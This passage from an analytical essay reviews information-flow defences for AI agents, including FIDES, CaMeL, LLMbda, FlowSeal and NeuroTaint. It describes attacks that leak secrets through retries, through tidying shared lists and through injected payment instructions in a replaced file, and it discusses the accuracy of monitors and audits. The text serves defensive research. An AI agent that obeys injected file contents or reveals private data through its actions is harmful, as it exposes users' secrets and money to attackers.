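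Checking replies is a fairly small engineering task, but finding all the other ways data can leave the system is much harder. In one of the ReLeak attacks, data left when background software opened a saved document, and a notification preview or an error report might leak data in the same way. A proof covers only the exits included in its model of the system. Limits on network connections can stop some leaks through exits that developers forget, although by that point the software may no longer have a record of which data a request contains.

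### What an action can reveal

The explicit secrecy that FIDES enforces does not cover side channels such as timing, or implicit flows, in which the agent's choice of action reveals a secret. Garby and colleagues found an implicit flow in CaMeL, whose interpreter tracks labels while it runs a plan. If the plan fails, an ordinary loop outside the interpreter tries again, and the labels from the failed attempt do not carry over. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt may reveal one bit. An attacker who can repeat this needs only fourteen bits to identify a four-digit PIN. CaMeL's developers tried to limit the leak by censoring error messages, but this provides no formal guarantee.

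Randori, an agent that Garby and colleagues wrote in LLMbda, avoids the problem by testing and revising its plan on artificial data until the plan works, and only then running it on the user's real accounts. The failed attempts can't reveal anything about the user's real data because they never use it. Developers can also reduce side channels by adding fixed delays or limiting how often an agent may retry.

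No design can eliminate implicit flows from a useful agent. People give an assistant access to their calendar so that its actions will depend on what is in it, and anyone who sees those actions can learn something about the calendar. Developers can still limit how much the actions reveal and who can see them.

### What a formal proof adds

The LLMbda proof puts a number on part of this leakage. Compare two runs of an agent that differ only in a secret, and let a and b be the probabilities that each run fails to finish. Let D measure how far apart the results visible to an outsider are, from 0 if they are identically distributed to 1 if they never overlap. Garby and colleagues prove that

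D ≤ (a + b) ÷ 2.

If the runs fail to finish 2% and 4% of the time, D is at most 3%, so an observer of the results learns very little. But a run counts as unfinished if the software halts it for breaking a policy. If a secret often determines whether the agent gets blocked, the failure rates a and b can be large, and the limit on D guarantees much less. The limit also applies only to a single run, so leaks can add up over many runs, and the proof does not cover timing.

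The proof also covers endorsement, which in LLMbda never loosens the data's confidentiality label. A bad endorsement may lead an agent to pay the wrong person, but it can't leak a secret through a tool that checks who may read the data. In PRUDENTIA, by contrast, a mistaken endorsement can leak a secret.

Researchers sometimes prove that a design is secure and then run different code. Garby and colleagues avoid this by proving their theorems about the same interpreter that runs the agent and calls the language model. But their guarantee covers only the program itself, and they assume that all data sources are inside it. Randori's bank, for example, was a simulation written in LLMbda. With a real bank, someone would have to label the bank's data correctly and put the right checks on its payment tools.

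Randori's record of two failures in 1,296 attacks is also less impressive than it appears. In about two thirds of the pairings of task and attack, the user's request would never have led the agent to call the tool the attacker needed, so the attack could feasibly have worked in only 423 runs. Both successful attacks came from the same pairing, in which the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent could not do the task without endorsing the file.

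Without permission to endorse data, the agent blocked this attack but completed fewer ordinary tasks. With Qwen3.7-plus, completion fell from 75% to 62.5%. Garby and colleagues consider the failure a limit of information-flow control, and I agree. The user told the agent to obey the file, and a record of the file's origin can't show whether it contains the payment she intended.

### Tracking data through a model's reasoning

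Giving each response the label of the whole context is safe if the labels are right, but it restricts a lot of harmless work. Finer tracking requires estimating which parts of the context the model used, and those estimates can miss parts it used or include parts it didn't.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, from September 2026, studies how outsiders can extract private information through ordinary requests, without prompt injection. In one of its three attacks, an outsider asked the agent to tidy a shared list of true and false claims about someone. The agent wrote nothing confidential, but by deleting the false claims it revealed that the remaining ones were true. The three attacks exposed between 43.8% and 75.6% of the sensitive items when tested against the best-known defence in the comparison, which relied on detailed written instructions to the model.

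FlowSeal, the researchers' own system, intercepts every attempt to write or share data, whether or not the agent's model identifies it as a disclosure. Its checker compares outgoing text with private records. FlowSeal reduced leaks from the same attacks to between 0.5% and 2.3%. In a small trial with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the tidying attack exposed 34.7% of sensitive items under a defence that only advised the agent, and none under FlowSeal.

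FlowSeal depends heavily on its checker. With the checker, the agent completed 72.4% of its ordinary tasks, and one of the attacks exposed 0.5% of the sensitive items. When the researchers replaced the checker with a rule that always blocked unknown recipients, the agent completed none of its ordinary tasks. With a rule that always allowed the output, the same attack exposed 24.9% of the sensitive items. The system's confidentiality proof does not cover the checker's mistakes, which in practice are the main risk.

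FlowSeal's checker sometimes misses paraphrased secrets and sometimes blocks messages that name a record without revealing its contents. FlowSeal also completed only 32.7% of the disclosures that the data's owner was willing to approve, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for four defences based on instructions or filters. The agent often failed to ask for permission, which better instructions might fix. Because the study excluded prompt injection and side channels, its low leak rates are weak evidence of protection against an attacker who uses either.

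### Memory and other agents

Labels can also disappear between tasks. An agent might summarise a stranger's email, save the summary as a note and read it in a later task. If the software then labels the note as the agent's own work, the stranger's content is treated as trusted. The same can happen when one agent passes a summary to another, which may treat it as a request from a trusted agent.

In the formal model of FIDES, a tool that saves data also saves its label, and a later read restores the label. But many databases and note-taking programs have nowhere to keep a label, and in the AgentDojo tests the software assigned labels when the agent read the data. Developers can fix this by storing labels alongside notes and treating any note without one as untrusted. Passing labels between companies is harder, because the recipient needs a reason to believe them. Both are engineering problems,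 but the second also requires companies to agree on a standard.

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a system that tries to recover lost connections after a run has finished. It uses the run's log to build a graph of how outside data moved through tools, memory and later sessions. For each consequential action, it looks first for a unique marker it had added to the outside text, then for copied wording and passages with a similar meaning. If it finds none of these, it asks a language model whether the agent would have acted the same way had the outside text been neutral. This step is meant to detect influence that leaves no trace in the wording, but the answer is only the model's prediction.

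The researchers tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios from 20 agent toolkits. Outside data influenced a consequential action in half of them. NeuroTaint missed 13 of these 200 cases and raised 16 false alarms in the other 200. The table shows where most of its errors occurred and how FIDES did on the same scenarios.

| Type of scenario | Number | NeuroTaint errors | FIDES errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text rewritten over several steps | 42 | 7 missed | 11 missed |
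| Outside text influences the choice of action | 40 | 3 missed | 23 missed |
| Data reused across sessions or agents | 30 | 2 missed | 25 missed |
| No influence, but the same topic | 14 | 14 false alarms | 9 false alarms |
| No influence, ordinary controls | 180 | 1 false alarm | 94 false alarms |

The comparison is unfair to FIDES in some ways. FIDES must allow or block an action before it happens, so it is designed to treat possible influence as a reason for caution, which explains many of its "false alarms". It also raised no alarms on four of the 20 toolkits, which looks more like a setup problem than a failure of label tracking. But its poor result across sessions does show the effect of not storing labels.

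NeuroTaint raised false alarms in all 14 scenarios where the agent's output merely resembled outside text on a related topic. These errors are worrying despite their small number because such resemblance is common in office work. A report on a project, for example, will resemble emails about the same project. A second model can help sort the alarms. When Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the flagged cases, it correctly dismissed all 16 false alarms, but it also dismissed eight real flows.

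The share of intended flows that NeuroTaint found fell when stronger models ran the agents, from 93.5% with GPT-4.1 mini to 54.7% with Claude Opus 4.6. Part of the drop occurred because the stronger model refused some attacks before they reached an action. The figures Cai and colleagues published don't separate those refusals from flows that NeuroTaint missed.

An audit also relies on a complete and accurate log. Wang and colleagues found few reports of logs that show whether anyone has tampered with them, and none of the benchmarks they catalogued tests the whole chain from an original source to a final result. Developers can improve both, but even then, a tool such as NeuroTaint can help a company find and repair a leak but can't recover the leaked data.

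### False text with an accurate label

Rules that limit an agent's actions do not stop a false summary from misleading its reader. In one of the text-only attacks that Costa and colleagues left out of their count, the agent told its user that a particular place was "incredibly gorgeous and worth a visit".

They reply that the text keeps its untrusted label, which the software can show to the user. Showing the label is useful if the warning is specific. A mark on every sentence of an email summary would soon be as easy to ignore as the banners on outside email. A warning that a supplier's new bank account appears only in a message from outside gives the person paying the bill something definite to check.

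Labels can't establish whether a claim is true, because an honest stranger's email is labeled untrusted and a trusted colleague can be wrong. If an email gives a new bank account for a supplier, software can compare it with the account in the company's records and hold the payment if they differ. But the records will be out of date if the supplier really has changed banks, so somebody will have to call the supplier to check, using a number that did not come from the email.
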